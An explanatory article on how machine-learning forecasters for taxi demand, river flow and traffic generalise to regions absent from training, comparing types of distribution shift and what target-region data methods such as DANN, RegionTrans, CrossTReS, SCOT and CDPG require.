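# How machine-learning forecasters generalise to regions absent from training, and which methods need labelled data from them

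## What does it mean to forecast for a region absent from training?

Cross-region forecasting uses a machine-learning model to predict what will happen in a place that contributed no data to the model's training. The place may be a city, a river basin or a climate zone, and the quantity forecast may be taxi trips, traffic speed, river flow or rainfall. A machine-learning forecaster is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets using past examples with known answers. These examples usually come from the place being forecast.

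Forecasters often cannot train a model on data from the region they want to forecast. Feng, Lawson and Shen (2020), in *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves and input-selection ensemble*, point out that very few gauges measure river flow in large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. For a taxi company the obstacle is cost, since it would have to collect new records and train a new model for every new city. Researchers call the regions that supply the training data source regions. The target region is where forecasts are wanted, and it supplies no data to the original training. Forecasts are usually less accurate in the target region than in the source regions, and the size of the drop depends on how the regions differ and on what the model takes as input.

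### The forecasting task

Taxi demand makes a convenient case. Ozeki, Yonekura and colleagues (2023), in *CROSS-Net*, describe a forecaster meant for cities outside its training data. They divide the map into hexagonal cells and the day into half-hour slots, count the trips in each cell and slot, and set the task as

y(t+1) = f( y(t−h), …, y(t); e(t−h), …, e(t) )

Here y(t) is the number of trips in one cell during slot t, e(t) stands for other inputs such as weather or land use, and h sets how far back the inputs go. Training estimates the function f.

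A training example pairs the inputs up to slot t with a label, the outcome observed in slot t+1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error between forecast and label across all examples from the source regions. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. A common choice of error is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction. If a model forecasts 10 and 5 trips where 12 and 4 took place, it misses by 2 and 1, so the mean absolute error is 1.5. CROSS-Net includes this error in its training objective, along with other terms. So does *TopoST* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster of traffic and trip demand trained on 20 datasets at once.

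*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines the source error as the expected loss over pairs of inputs and labels from the source regions, and the target error as the same expectation over pairs from the target region. Ordinary training on source data minimises only the source error. A low source error implies a low target error only to the extent that the source and target regions are alike.

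### Yesterday's label is today's input

In forecasting, unlike in image recognition, the correct answer becomes available a little later without anyone having to label it. For example, the number of trips between 8:30 and 9:00 is the label for the forecast made at 8:30, and at 9:00 it becomes an input to the next forecast. A region can therefore be absent from training and still supply recent observations whenever the model runs.

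Some forecasters that need no training data from the target region still need recent measurements from it as input, while others do not. CROSS-Net takes the last six half-hour counts, three hours in all, from the entire target region. Ozeki and colleagues consider this a light requirement and suggest crowdsourcing as one way to meet it. Wei and colleagues tested TopoST on six further datasets, among them Chicago taxis and Shanghai traffic speeds, in what they call a zero-shot setting, with no training examples from the target and no change to the parameters. The model still needs the previous 24 hours of measurements from the target to forecast the next 24, so a city without sensors could not use it. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately left past river flow out of their inputs because an ungauged river has no such record.

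Recent observations help a great deal, mainly because they show the region's usual level. TopoST subtracts each location's recent mean, divides by its recent standard deviation, makes the forecast on that common scale and then converts it back. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a step on customers and dates that were both outside the training data. When they forecast 24 values of electricity consumption from the previous 168, the mean squared error was 23.55 if they scaled everything by one mean and spread from the training data, and 0.93 if they scaled each window by its own. For road traffic, the same change raised the error slightly, from 6.51 to 7.30, because the traffic sensors already resembled one another and there was little to correct.

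Rescaling also discards information. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a signal with a ceiling. Two stretches of the signal can have the same shape while one is close to the ceiling and the other is far below it. Rescaling makes the two stretches identical, even though the signal continues differently after each.

A target region that supplies live observations also builds up labelled examples. With six half-hour slots as input and one to forecast, the first complete example exists after three and a half hours. The region still counts as absent from training as long as nobody uses these examples to fit or adjust the model.

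### How two cities can differ

In an invented example, city A supplied the training data and averages 12 taxi trips per map cell per half hour, while city B supplied none and averages 3. Rain raises demand in A because people take taxis instead of walking, but it may lower demand in B because people stay at home.

**Covariate shift** means that the inputs are distributed differently in the two cities, but the same input leads to the same distribution of outcomes in both. Suppose B differs from A only in being wetter and having more quiet cells, so a quiet cell in the rain behaves the same way in both cities. The rule learned in A then holds in B. The only problem is that training may have included few examples of the conditions common in B.

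**Conditional shift** means that the same input leads to a different distribution of outcomes in the new region. Suppose a model learns in region A that rain adds 3 trips to the previous count, but in region B rain reduces the count by 1. If a cell in B had 3 trips in the last time slot and it starts to rain, the model forecasts 6 trips and about 2 take place. The error of about 4 trips is larger than the cell's average demand. More data from A would not help, because the model would only learn more precisely a rule that is wrong in B.

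**Label shift** means that the overall distribution of outcomes differs between regions, as when one city averages 12 trips and another averages 3.

These shifts can occur together, and label shift is often a by-product of one of the others. The type of shift depends largely on the model's inputs. Suppose the only inputs are the time and the weather, and a dry Tuesday at eight brings 12 trips in A and 3 in B. The same input then has different outcomes, which is conditional shift. Suppose instead that the previous count is also an input. A typical cell in B has a previous count of 3, as do some quiet cells in A. If those quiet cells also go on to produce about 3 trips, the same gap between the cities is covariate shift, and a model trained on A can handle it. The previous count does not help with rain, at least until the shower has lasted long enough to affect the counts.

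How much a conditional shift adds to the error also depends on covariate shift. If the forecasts for B were perfect in dry weather and missed by 4 trips in rain, the mean absolute error would be 0.4 trips if it rained in one slot out of ten and 1.6 if it rained in four.

There is a real example of the rain effect reversing. Alsaleh and Farooq (2022), in *The Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic on Ridesourcing Services Differed Between Small Towns*, compared app-based rides in Chicago with those in Innisfil, an Ontario town of about 37,000 people. Before the pandemic, Chicago averaged about 203,365 rides a day and Innisfil 216. In their models of demand during the pandemic, rain was associated with more rides in Chicago and fewer in Innisfil. Innisfil subsidises Uber trips instead of running fixed bus routes, so people there ride to work, school and the doctor, while Chicagoans ride mostly for other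 purposes. This difference may or may not explain the reversal. Because the rain effects are associations in models fitted to data from an unusual period, they are good evidence that the sign can differ between places but poor evidence of how large the effects are.

Sometimes there is no answer to whether two regions follow the same rule linking inputs to outcomes. If region B gets snow and region A never does, A's records cannot determine what effect snow would have there, and any assumed effect fits the data equally well. Chen and Xia prove more generally that where the inputs of two regions do not overlap, the usual measure of conditional shift, or difference in this rule, can take arbitrary values. They instead compare outcomes at neighbouring inputs, which they match by optimal transport, a way of pairing up two distributions with the least total distance. Their algorithm needs labelled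 samples.

The literature does not agree on names for these shifts. Chen and Xia use "concept shift" for what others call conditional shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls label shift "prior probability shift" and adds the condition that the inputs belonging to any given outcome stay the same. Most confusingly, *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on prediction from tables of data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in the inputs within each class of outcome, reversing the roles of inputs and outcomes. Berthelier and colleagues use "conditional shift" as in the taxi example, for a change in what follows from the same recent past.

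### A new period, a new site, a new region

"Unseen data" can refer to three situations that differ greatly in difficulty. The data may come from a new period in a region the model was trained on, such as next year in city A. They may come from an unmonitored site among monitored ones, such as a river without a gauge whose neighbours all have gauges. Or they may come from a region with no training data at all, such as city B when the model was trained only on city A.

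Feng and colleagues ran all three tests on American river basins. To test a new period, they trained on 671 basins with data from 1985 to 1995 and tested on the same basins from 1995 to 2005. To test unmonitored sites, they divided 531 basins at random into twelve groups and held out one group at a time. To test a missing region, they divided the country into seven contiguous blocks, trained on six and tested on the seventh. Random removal is the easier test because a held-out basin usually has neighbours in the training data with similar climate and terrain, whereas removing a block can remove an entire type of landscape. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) makes the same comparison by drawing the training basins either from one region or from across the whole study area.

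Hydrologists score such forecasts by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow. In the new-period test, the median basin scored 0.74. When training excluded a basin's whole region, the regional medians fell by 0.22 on average, with drops ranging from 0.10 to 0.60. In the arid Southwest, the median fell from 0.74 to 0.17 at best. Both tests used the same later decade, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference.

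Forecasting for a later period can be harder than forecasting for an unseen region. Ozeki and colleagues scored CROSS-Net by the share of forecasts that were off by fewer than two trips. On public data from New York, Chicago and San Francisco, the share was 85.5% when they split the data at random, 79.8% in unseen cities and 76.8% in a later period. On their own records from five Japanese regions, it was 79.9% for the random split and 76.9% in unseen regions, but it dropped to 53.6% in the later period. They attribute that drop to sparse data, because the Japanese operators were small and had few trips per half hour.

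### Leaving one region out

The standard way to simulate a missing region is the leave-one-region-out test. With three cities, the researcher trains on two and tests on the third, repeating this until each city has been the target once. The result is informative as long as no data from the left-out city was used in training or tuning. The sample of regions is still small, because three cities give only three results, even if the data cover millions of trips.

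Raw errors are hard to compare between cities with different average demand. A mean absolute error of 1 trip is a twelfth of the average demand in city A and a third in city B. It is fairer to use the same test city and change only where the training data came from.

In *Ozone*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare training a traffic-safety model within a city with training it elsewhere. Ozone is a research platform that converts traffic recordings from many sources into one format. For the cross-city test, they trained the model on two cities and tested it on a third, cycling through the combinations. They measured crash-risk prediction by the area under the curve, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen risky case above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.86 within a city and 0.79 across cities.

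Zheng and colleagues report a "transfer efficiency" of 92%, the ratio of the two figures. This ratio understates the loss, because guessing alone would score 58%. The model's advantage over guessing fell by about a fifth, from 0.36 to 0.29.

Differences in file format and units should explain little of that loss, since the platform had already removed most of them. Zheng and colleagues mention that traffic behaviour, road geometry and sensor quality still differ under a common format. Some of these differences change which situations the model is applied to, and others may change what follows from the same situation. Either kind could explain the drop from 0.86 to 0.79, and telling them apart would require labelled data from the third city.

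## What does each kind of method need from the new region?

A company entering a new city rarely has labelled data from it, and methods for cross-region forecasting differ mainly in what they use instead. Ozeki and colleagues sort the methods into two groups. Transfer learning applies what a model has learned in regions with plenty of data to a region with little, but it still needs some labelled data or historical records from the target region. Representation learning converts each place into a set of features, in the hope that a model trained on those features in one city will also work in another that has no labelled data. Ozeki and colleagues put CROSS-Net in this second group, but add that learning features is not enough on its own. Earlier methods trained their features only to reproduce the input data, so the features may still reflect regional peculiarities and may not help with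 the forecast.

### An assumption in place of labels

Supervised transfer estimates P(y | x), the probability of each outcome y given inputs x, in the target region. This requires labelled data from that region, meaning pairs of inputs and outcomes. Representation methods don't need these labels because they assume that P(y | x) is the same in the target region as in the source regions, at least once the model has converted x into suitable features.

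Importance weighting, a way of training on source examples as if they came from the target region, makes the exchange exact. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, a standard reference from 2010, explain the idea. Each source example counts in proportion to how much more common it is in the target region (T) than in the source region (S):

weight(x, y) = P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = [ P_T(x) / P_S(x) ] × [ P_T(y | x) / P_S(y | x) ]

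We can estimate P_T(x) / P_S(x) using unlabelled inputs from both regions, but estimating P_T(y | x) / P_S(y | x) requires target labels. Under covariate shift, the second ratio equals 1 everywhere, so it drops out of the formula and no target labels are needed.

Suppose it rains in one half-hour slot out of ten in city A and in four out of ten in city B. Each rainy example from A then gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each dry one gets 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Calculating these weights requires weather records from B but no trip counts. If rain affects demand in the same way in both cities, the weighted model suits B better than the unweighted one. But if rain adds 3 trips in A and removes 1 in B, the weighting gives more influence to the examples that are misleading for B. B's weather records can't reveal this mistake, but trip counts from a few rainy half-hours there could.

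Representation methods apply the same reasoning to features. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) explains that the best predictor for the target cannot be estimated without target labels. Researchers therefore usually assume that the rules in the two regions are related, and look for features that are distributed more similarly in both without losing accuracy on the source.

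How plausible this is depends on the model's inputs. *GREAT* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from rivers. The temperature of shallow streams follows air temperature closely, while deep water warms slowly. The relationship between air and water temperature therefore varies with depth, but a model that takes both air temperature and depth as inputs may learn one rule that covers shallow and deep rivers.

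Even a shared rule does not always make labels unnecessary. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem that Ben-David and Urner proved in 2012 for a case that looks ideal. The same input has the same outcome in both regions, and every input is at least half as common in the source region as in the target region. Even so, no method can guarantee an error below ε with probability 1 − δ if it has fewer source and unlabelled target examples, taken together, than

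√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

where |X| is the number of different inputs that can occur. With a million possible inputs and both ε and δ set to 0.1, the limit is about 775 examples. A single labelled target example would be enough, because in this construction every input in the target region has the same outcome. The theorem covers a worst case, in which the outcome for one input reveals nothing about the outcomes for similar inputs. Taxi demand is more regular than that, so adaptation may need far fewer examples in practice.

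Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, show that under covariate shift, labels from the target region can help slightly or dramatically, depending on how well the source data cover the inputs that are common in that region. If it almost never rains in city A, A's records give a poor estimate of the effect of rain, even when that effect is the same in city B. A few labelled rainy time slots from B would then improve the estimate a great deal.

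### Five levels of target data

A city without labelled data may still have weather records, a live feed of trip counts or a land-use map, and each supports a different kind of method.

TrAdaBoost, which Pan and Yang describe, needs labelled examples from the target region. It trains a series of models on source and target examples together but measures error only on the target ones. After each round it gives less weight to the source examples that the latest model got wrong. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) needs only unlabelled inputs from the target region during training. It learns to predict source outcomes from features that a second network cannot use to tell the regions apart. The forecaster in *Chronos-2* (2026) can forecast a series from a new dataset without further training, but it takes that series' past values as input.

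Some regions have no past values to give the model. *Bridge* (2026) covers delivery orders in city districts, some of which have no order history. For those districts, the model has only a fixed list of numbers, which can summarise geography and population. GREAT, the method of Luo and colleagues, predicts daily water temperature in watersheds absent from its training data, without local calibration.

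| What the target region supplies | Example | What the method must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for training | TrAdaBoost | The labelled examples are typical of the region, and some source data follow the same rule |
| Unlabelled inputs during training | DANN | Once the features look alike in both regions, the same features lead to the same outcomes |
| Recent observations at forecast time only | *Chronos-2* | Similar histories continue in similar ways everywhere |
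| A region descriptor only | *Bridge* | Districts with similar descriptions have similar demand |
| Nothing | GREAT | One rule linking inputs to outcomes holds in every region |

A region that meets one of these requirements may not be able to meet the ones listed below it. A city with good weather records but no trip counter can supply unlabelled inputs for DANN but has no trip history for Chronos-2. A city with a new trip counter but nobody to retrain a model can supply some history for Chronos-2 but cannot use DANN, which has to be retrained for each new region.

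Weather records and satellite images are unlabelled, but a month of past taxi demand is labelled data because each count in it is also a label. This may be why Ozeki and colleagues mention labelled data and historical records together.

Crop mapping is a cleaner test of DANN, since the inputs are satellite measurements and the labels are crop types. *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (2025) reports how models trained at one site performed at others without using labels from the new sites. At a similar site, a model worked well without adaptation, and DANN improved it further. At a moderately different site, the unadapted model often identified less than half of the corn correctly. DANN recovered much of the loss for corn and soybean but did worse on the mixed category of other land. At the most distant site, DANN still improved the results for the main crops,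 but they remained unreliable. These results fit the idea that the assumption of a shared rule weakens as sites become less alike, although a single source site is limited evidence.

*Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (2025) describes a comparable result for crop yields. A variant of DANN predicted yields across two American ecological regions, the Eastern Temperate Forests and the Great Plains, with lower errors than an ordinary neural network and a random forest. Both of those models lost much of their accuracy when moved from one region to the other.

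Methods that rely on recent observations differ in how much history they need. CROSS-Net takes three hours of demand from the target city, along with land-use information and statistics on where trips begin and end. When Ozeki and colleagues removed the recent demand and kept the other two inputs, accuracy fell from about 80% to 69.5%. *VaryST* (2026) uses longer histories. Some traffic models learn a fixed set of numbers for each sensor during training, so they have none for a sensor installed later. VaryST instead computes each sensor's description from that sensor's long-term record, so it can describe a new sensor as soon as a record exists.

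Even a method said to need "nothing" from the new region needs some information about it to make a forecast specific to that region. A model with no information about city B could only give the forecast it would give for any unknown city, such as A's average of 12 trips. GREAT takes as input the weather at each stream and physical attributes such as width and depth. Those attributes could count as a region descriptor, so the boundary between the last two rows of the table is blurred. Other methods combine levels. *Generalising Traffic Forecasting to Regions without Traffic Observations* (Su, Sarvi and colleagues, 2025) proposes GenCast for areas without traffic sensors. It uses location descriptions and weather, as well as live traffic data from an adjoining area.

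### Transfer and representation overlap

Pan and Yang use "transfer learning" much more broadly than Ozeki and colleagues do. Their definition covers any use of knowledge from a source to improve prediction in a target, where the two differ in their inputs or in the rule linking inputs to outcomes. They distinguish three settings:

- **Inductive transfer learning** is for cases where the prediction task differs, for example because P(y | x) has changed. It requires some target labels.
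- **Transductive transfer learning** is for cases where the task is the same but the inputs differ. It uses source labels and some unlabelled target data, and no target labels. Pan and Yang place domain adaptation here.
- **Unsupervised transfer learning** has no labels in either place and serves purposes such as grouping similar items.

By this taxonomy, DANN is a transfer method even though it needs no target labels. Transfer learning needs labels from the new region only in the inductive setting. GREAT fits none of the three settings because it trains with source labels but no target data of any kind. Luo and colleagues say that transfer learning is meant to improve a model for one known target, while GREAT is meant to produce a single model for many unknown ones.

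Representation learning also overlaps with transfer, so knowing that a method learns a representation does not tell a user what data to collect. Pan and Yang list four things that a method can carry from source to target: training examples, features, model parameters and relationships among the data. They find that only features are used in all three transfer settings. Ada-STGCN and ST-DAN, two of the methods that Ozeki and colleagues compare with CROSS-Net, transfer by making the features of different cities more alike. A neural network fine-tuned on target labels (trained further on them) also forecasts from learned features, most of which may come from the source regions.

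### What "zero-shot" can mean

In the literature on general forecasting models, "zero-shot" means predicting without estimating parameters for the target, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines it. The model still forecasts from the observed history of the new series, so a city with years of trip records can be a zero-shot target. *Chronos-2* uses the term the same way, as do Wei and colleagues for TopoST.

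Fan, Lu and Jia (2026), in *ZeroDiff*, use the term for places where nobody has ever measured the outcome, and they contrast this with the zero-shot claims for models such as Chronos. Strictly, ZeroDiff reconstructs a missing series from weather and other inputs covering the same dates, and does not forecast the future. Its initial estimate has the form

ŷ = μ̂ + σ̂ · f(x)

where f(x) is the expected pattern of rises and falls on a standard scale, and μ̂ and σ̂ are the location's estimated mean and spread. TopoST calculates the mean and spread from recent measurements. ZeroDiff has to infer them from the inputs, and then uses a further model, trained at measured locations, to correct the remaining errors.

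Fan and colleagues explicitly assume that the size of the outcome varies between places but its response to the inputs is shared. In the taxi example, a good estimate of μ̂ could correct for B's lower average demand. Rescaling could not correct for rain having the opposite effect there, because σ̂ is a spread and cannot be negative, so multiplying by it never turns a rise into a fall. ZeroDiff also gives more weight to training locations whose mean and spread are close to those estimated for the target. Unlabelled inputs from the target therefore influence its training, even though the method is called zero-shot.

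A model labelled zero-shot may still have been trained on data from the target region. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* notes that training on an earlier part of the target's history does not in itself leak test data. That is reasonable when testing forecasts of a new period, but such a test gives little evidence of how well the model would forecast a region absent from training.

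Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that models whose parameters are left unchanged can still have access to different information. One may have trained on a large collection of time series, while another may look up similar series in an external store while forecasting. They want researchers to report where the training data came from, what any such store contains and which inputs are available at forecast time, and they propose separate rankings for models with different access. For a claim about unseen regions, the most important disclosure is whether the training data or the store contains records from the target region.

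### Labels used for tuning

Target labels can also influence a model without entering its training data. Every method has settings, such as how strongly to align the features of two regions. A researcher who tries several values and keeps the one with the lowest error in the target region has used target labels.

Research on unsupervised domain adaptation often uses labelled target data to choose models or settings, even though the problem by definition provides no such labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) finds that most of the papers it discusses chose their final models by accuracy on labelled target data. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) concludes from a similar review that unrealistic or irreproducible validation made many methods look better than they were. *ADATIME* (2022) reports the same practice in time-series research,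 but also finds that realistic ways of choosing settings can work.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, measured how much accuracy is lost on medical images when models are chosen without target labels. They trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms and tried 13 label-free rules for choosing among them. In a test of recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from a different dataset, the best adapted model reached 93.2% accuracy, but identifying it required target labels. The model selected using the best label-free rule reached 85.7%. Across eleven tests, the gap averaged 6.4 percentage points. It would probably be larger in practice, because the researchers needed target labels to know which label-free rule was best.

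Comparisons between methods are also misleading unless both models are selected the same way. In the brain-scan test, a model trained without adaptation reached 88.2% when Xiong and colleagues selected it with target labels, and 80.9% under the label-free rule. Adaptation added about 5 points under either kind of selection. But comparing the adapted model selected without labels (85.7%) with the unadapted one selected with them (88.2%) would wrongly suggest that adaptation did harm.

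CROSS-Net may have a similar problem. Ozeki and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 for two weights in its training objective and report the resulting accuracy in unseen regions. They do not describe using a separate region to choose the weights. If they chose them using those accuracies, the reported results depend partly on labels from the unseen regions. GREAT avoids this by using sparse labels from a third group of regions to guide its training before the test on unseen watersheds.

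Someone with a few target labels can use them openly. Xiong and colleagues found that using a small number of target labels to choose the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) question whether model selection is the best use of such labels, since training on them often gives better results.

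## How does supervised transfer use target labels, and how many does it need?

The most common way to train on a few target labels is fine-tuning, which takes a finished source model and continues its training on examples from the target region. Jin, Chen and Yang (2022), in *Selective Cross-City Transfer Learning for Traffic Prediction*, write it as two searches:

θ_S = the parameters θ that minimise L_S(θ)

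θ_T = the parameters θ that minimise L_T(θ), starting from θ_S

L_S is the forecast error on source labels and L_T the forecast error on target labels. Each step of the second search makes forecasts for some target examples, compares them with the labels and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

θ ← θ − α ∇L_T(θ)

where α sets the size of the step. The source data affect this second search only through its starting point. The starting point matters a great deal, because a few days of labels cannot determine all the parameters of a neural network, and many of them end up close to where they began.

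Fine-tuning can update all of a model's parameters or only some. In *UrbanPulse*, Yang and Schläpfer (2025) trained a model of people's movements between places in Los Angeles and adapted it to San Francisco. They first froze the early layers, which they expected to hold patterns common to both cities, and updated only the upper layers and the output. The mean squared error, in units of one hundredth, fell from 0.72 to 0.68. When they then fine-tuned all the parameters from that starting point, it rose to 1.32, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a model learned before. The mean absolute error fell from 2.03 before adaptation to 1.13 with the early layers frozen, then rose to 1.39 after full fine-tuning. Squared error weights large misses more heavily, so compared with no adaptation, full fine-tuning seems to have improved the typical forecast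 but made some of the large misses worse.

### How many labels does one correction need?

The simplest form of fine-tuning adjusts one parameter, the constant that a model adds to every forecast. Suppose a source model's forecasts in the target region are 2 trips too high on average, and its errors on individual labels have a standard deviation of 6. Leaving the constant unchanged gives it a squared error of 2² = 4. Correcting it by the average error over n independent labels gives an expected squared error of 6²/n = 36/n. The two are equal at n = 9, so with fewer than nine labels the correction makes the forecasts worse on average.

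A partial correction does better than either. If the forecaster subtracts only a fraction w of the estimated offset, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × 4 + w² × 36/n

and the best fraction is w = 4 / (4 + 36/n). At nine labels that is one half, and the error falls to 2. With a single label the best fraction is 0.1 and the error is 3.6, so even one label helps a little if the forecaster barely trusts it. With 36 labels the fraction is 0.8 and the error is 0.8.

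The best fraction depends on b, which nobody knows in practice. Anyone who knew b could subtract it without needing labels. Nine labels estimate b with a standard error of 2, which is as large as b. Choosing the fraction from a wrong guess at b can increase the error. If the true offset were 6, correcting by half with nine labels would leave an error of 10, compared with 4 for the full correction.

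Real fine-tuning makes the same compromise implicitly. The number of steps, the step size and the choice of frozen layers all determine how far the target labels can move the model from its source. For example, if each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the estimated offset, stopping after seven steps corrects about half of the offset.

Nine is also an optimistic count because it assumes the labels are independent. The same concert, storm or train strike can affect successive half-hours in one city. If half of each slot's deviation carries over to the next, the break-even point rises from nine labels to about 26. The labels also have to cover the conditions that matter, since labels from a dry month can't be used to estimate the effect of rain.

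### Matching, meta-learning and reweighting, 2018 to 2022

The first methods built for transfer between cities tried to get more out of a few days of labels. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-City Transfer Learning for Deep Spatio-Temporal Prediction*, proposed RegionTrans, which matches small areas of two cities instead of treating each city as a whole. They tested it on bike trips in Washington, Chicago and New York, with each city cut into one-kilometre cells. For every target cell, RegionTrans finds the source cell whose counts correlate best with it over the days for which both cities have data. Where a longer public record exists, such as social-media check-ins, it can use that for the matching instead. It then trains a network on the source city and fine-tunes it to minimise

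(1 − w) × Σ (forecast − label)² + w × Σ ρ × ‖x_target − x_match‖²

where x stands for the features that the network computes for a cell, ρ is the correlation between the two matched cells, and w is 0.75 by default. The first sum needs target labels. The second pulls each target cell's features towards those of its match. Apart from the optional check-ins and ordinary context such as weather, the only target data in training are one or three days of bike counts.

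With Washington as the source and one day of Chicago counts, RegionTrans reached a root mean squared error of 0.587, compared with 0.652 for the best ordinary fine-tuned network. Matching explains perhaps half of that gap, because switching it off (w = 0) raised the error by at most 5%, and RegionTrans also used a different network from the methods it was compared with. Correlation is also an imperfect measure of similarity, because two cells whose trip counts rise and fall together match perfectly even if one has four times as many trips.

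MetaST, the method of *Learning from Multiple Cities* (2019), trains on the source cities to find parameters that forecast well after a small adjustment, whereas ordinary training finds parameters that already forecast those cities well. This is called meta-learning. MetaST adjusts the parameters by gradient descent on a sample from a source city, then measures their error on a fresh sample from the same city. It changes the starting parameters to reduce that error, and repeats the process across the source cities. It also stores a memory of typical demand patterns, built by grouping similar areas. The model uses target labels only at the end, when it makes the same small adjustment on a sample from the target city. *CIWI-CKT* (Fofanah, Wen and colleagues, 2026) still poses the problem this way, calling the target's few labelled examples a "support set" and training a traffic model to adapt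 to it.

Jin and colleagues noticed that RegionTrans and MetaST both train on the source city without taking the target into account. To test the effect, they trained models on Chicago taxi data for increasing lengths of time and fine-tuned each on Washington. Longer training kept reducing the error in Chicago but not in Washington, where the error rose under ordinary training and stayed about level under meta-learning.

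Their remedy, CrossTReS, gives every source area a weight λ that says how much its examples count. It sets the weights by rehearsing the whole transfer:

1. Take a few training steps on the weighted source data.
2. Take a few fine-tuning steps on the target labels.
3. Measure the error on a batch of target labels.
4. Change the weights so that this error would have been lower.

CrossTReS therefore uses target labels both during and after source training. It also uses road maps, amenity maps and trip records from both cities to compute the features that determine λ. With New York as the source and Washington as the target, 60% to 80% of New York's areas ended with weights below 0.25. Manhattan kept much higher weights than the outer boroughs.

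Jin and colleagues then ran the rival transfer methods on the same underlying network. The table gives the root mean squared error for forecasts of hourly taxi trips in Washington, with Chicago as the source. ARIMA is a classical statistical time-series model.

| Method | 3 days of target labels | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, Washington data only | 5.20 | 5.19 | 5.18 |
| Neural network, Washington data only | 6.83 | 5.74 | 4.85 |
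| Fine-tuning | 4.57 | 4.36 | 4.15 |
| RegionTrans | 4.63 | 4.35 | 4.16 |
| MetaST | 4.62 | 4.35 | 4.08 |
| CrossTReS | 4.27 | 4.03 | 3.87 |

A network fine-tuned on three days of target data beat the same network trained from scratch on thirty. Bikes were the exception, with an error of 2.70 after three days of fine-tuning and 2.49 after thirty days of training from scratch. When every method used the same network, RegionTrans and MetaST did not improve much on plain fine-tuning, but CrossTReS cut the error by about 7% at every amount of data.

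The column headings don't count all the target labels. Jin and colleagues also set aside two months of Washington data for validation, and may have used those labels for tuning. A city with only three days of records couldn't do this.

### Current methods, and the target data each one trains on

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOT*, return to the matching of areas but drop the rule that each area has exactly one match. SCOT computes features for every district from trips within its own city, then measures the distance C_ij between source district i and target district j. Optimal transport finds the matching strengths P_ij that minimise the total

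Σ P_ij × C_ij

with an added term that keeps the matching from becoming too sharp. All source districts must send out equal shares, and all target districts must receive equal shares. With four source districts and two target districts, each source district sends out a quarter of the total and each target district receives half, so no single district can absorb every match. Training then pulls strongly matched districts together in feature space and pushes the others apart.

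SCOT trains on the target's trip records and a map of which districts adjoin, but uses no target labels. It fits a simple regression to the source labels and applies it unchanged to the target. Its data requirements therefore make it a representation method, even though it descends from RegionTrans. It estimates fixed quantities for each district (economic output, population and carbon emissions) rather than forecasting over time. In transfer from Xi'an to Beijing, SCOT's mean absolute error for economic output was 115, compared with 158 for the best rival and 264 without any alignment.

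Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the source error plus a gap that shrinks as alignment improves. The proof assumes the shared rule, that a single function turns features into outcomes in both cities. Without labels from Beijing, SCOT cannot be used to check this assumption.

*Bridge* forecasts delivery demand partly by looking up similar past situations in the source city. Each entry in its memory contains a description of the district, the time of day, 24 consecutive demand readings and the 24 that followed. For each forecast, it finds the eight most similar entries from the same time of day and averages their later readings, giving closer matches more weight. It multiplies this average by a learned factor and adds it to the forecast of a graph network, which passes information between districts with similar descriptions.

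The cross-city tests used no target data in training. Each city had about thirty districts, and at forecast time the model received descriptions of all the target city's districts and recent demand from all but ten of them. Averaged over twelve pairs of cities, the mean absolute error was 3.73 with retrieval and 3.90 without, a modest improvement of about 4%. Retrieval helped in every pair.

Among the three current methods, only CDPG trains on target labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Alignment to Parameter Generation*, published in November, built it to forecast data traffic at mobile-phone base stations. They argue that a few noisy days are a poor basis for matching the data of two cities, and that it is better to generate a forecaster for each station directly. The procedure has four stages:

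1. Train a separate small forecaster, of about 6,000 parameters, for every base station in the source cities.
2. Describe each station by a satellite image, a language model's written description of that image, and the most similar of ten typical traffic patterns.
3. Train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a finished output step by step, to produce a station's parameters from its description.
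4. Generate parameters for each target station and fine-tune them on three days of its traffic.

The method uses the three days of target traffic twice, first to pick the station's typical pattern and then as labels for fine-tuning. The version that Wang, Lin and colleagues report "without fine-tuning" therefore still uses target traffic to pick the pattern, but not to adjust any parameters.

Three days of half-hourly readings, with twelve readings as input to each forecast, make roughly 130 training examples per station. That is very few for 6,000 parameters, and accuracy depended heavily on their starting values. In Shanghai, starting from random parameters and applying the same fine-tuning gave a mean absolute error of 0.259. The generated parameters gave 0.195 before fine-tuning and 0.179 after it. MetaST reached 0.211 with the same three days of data.

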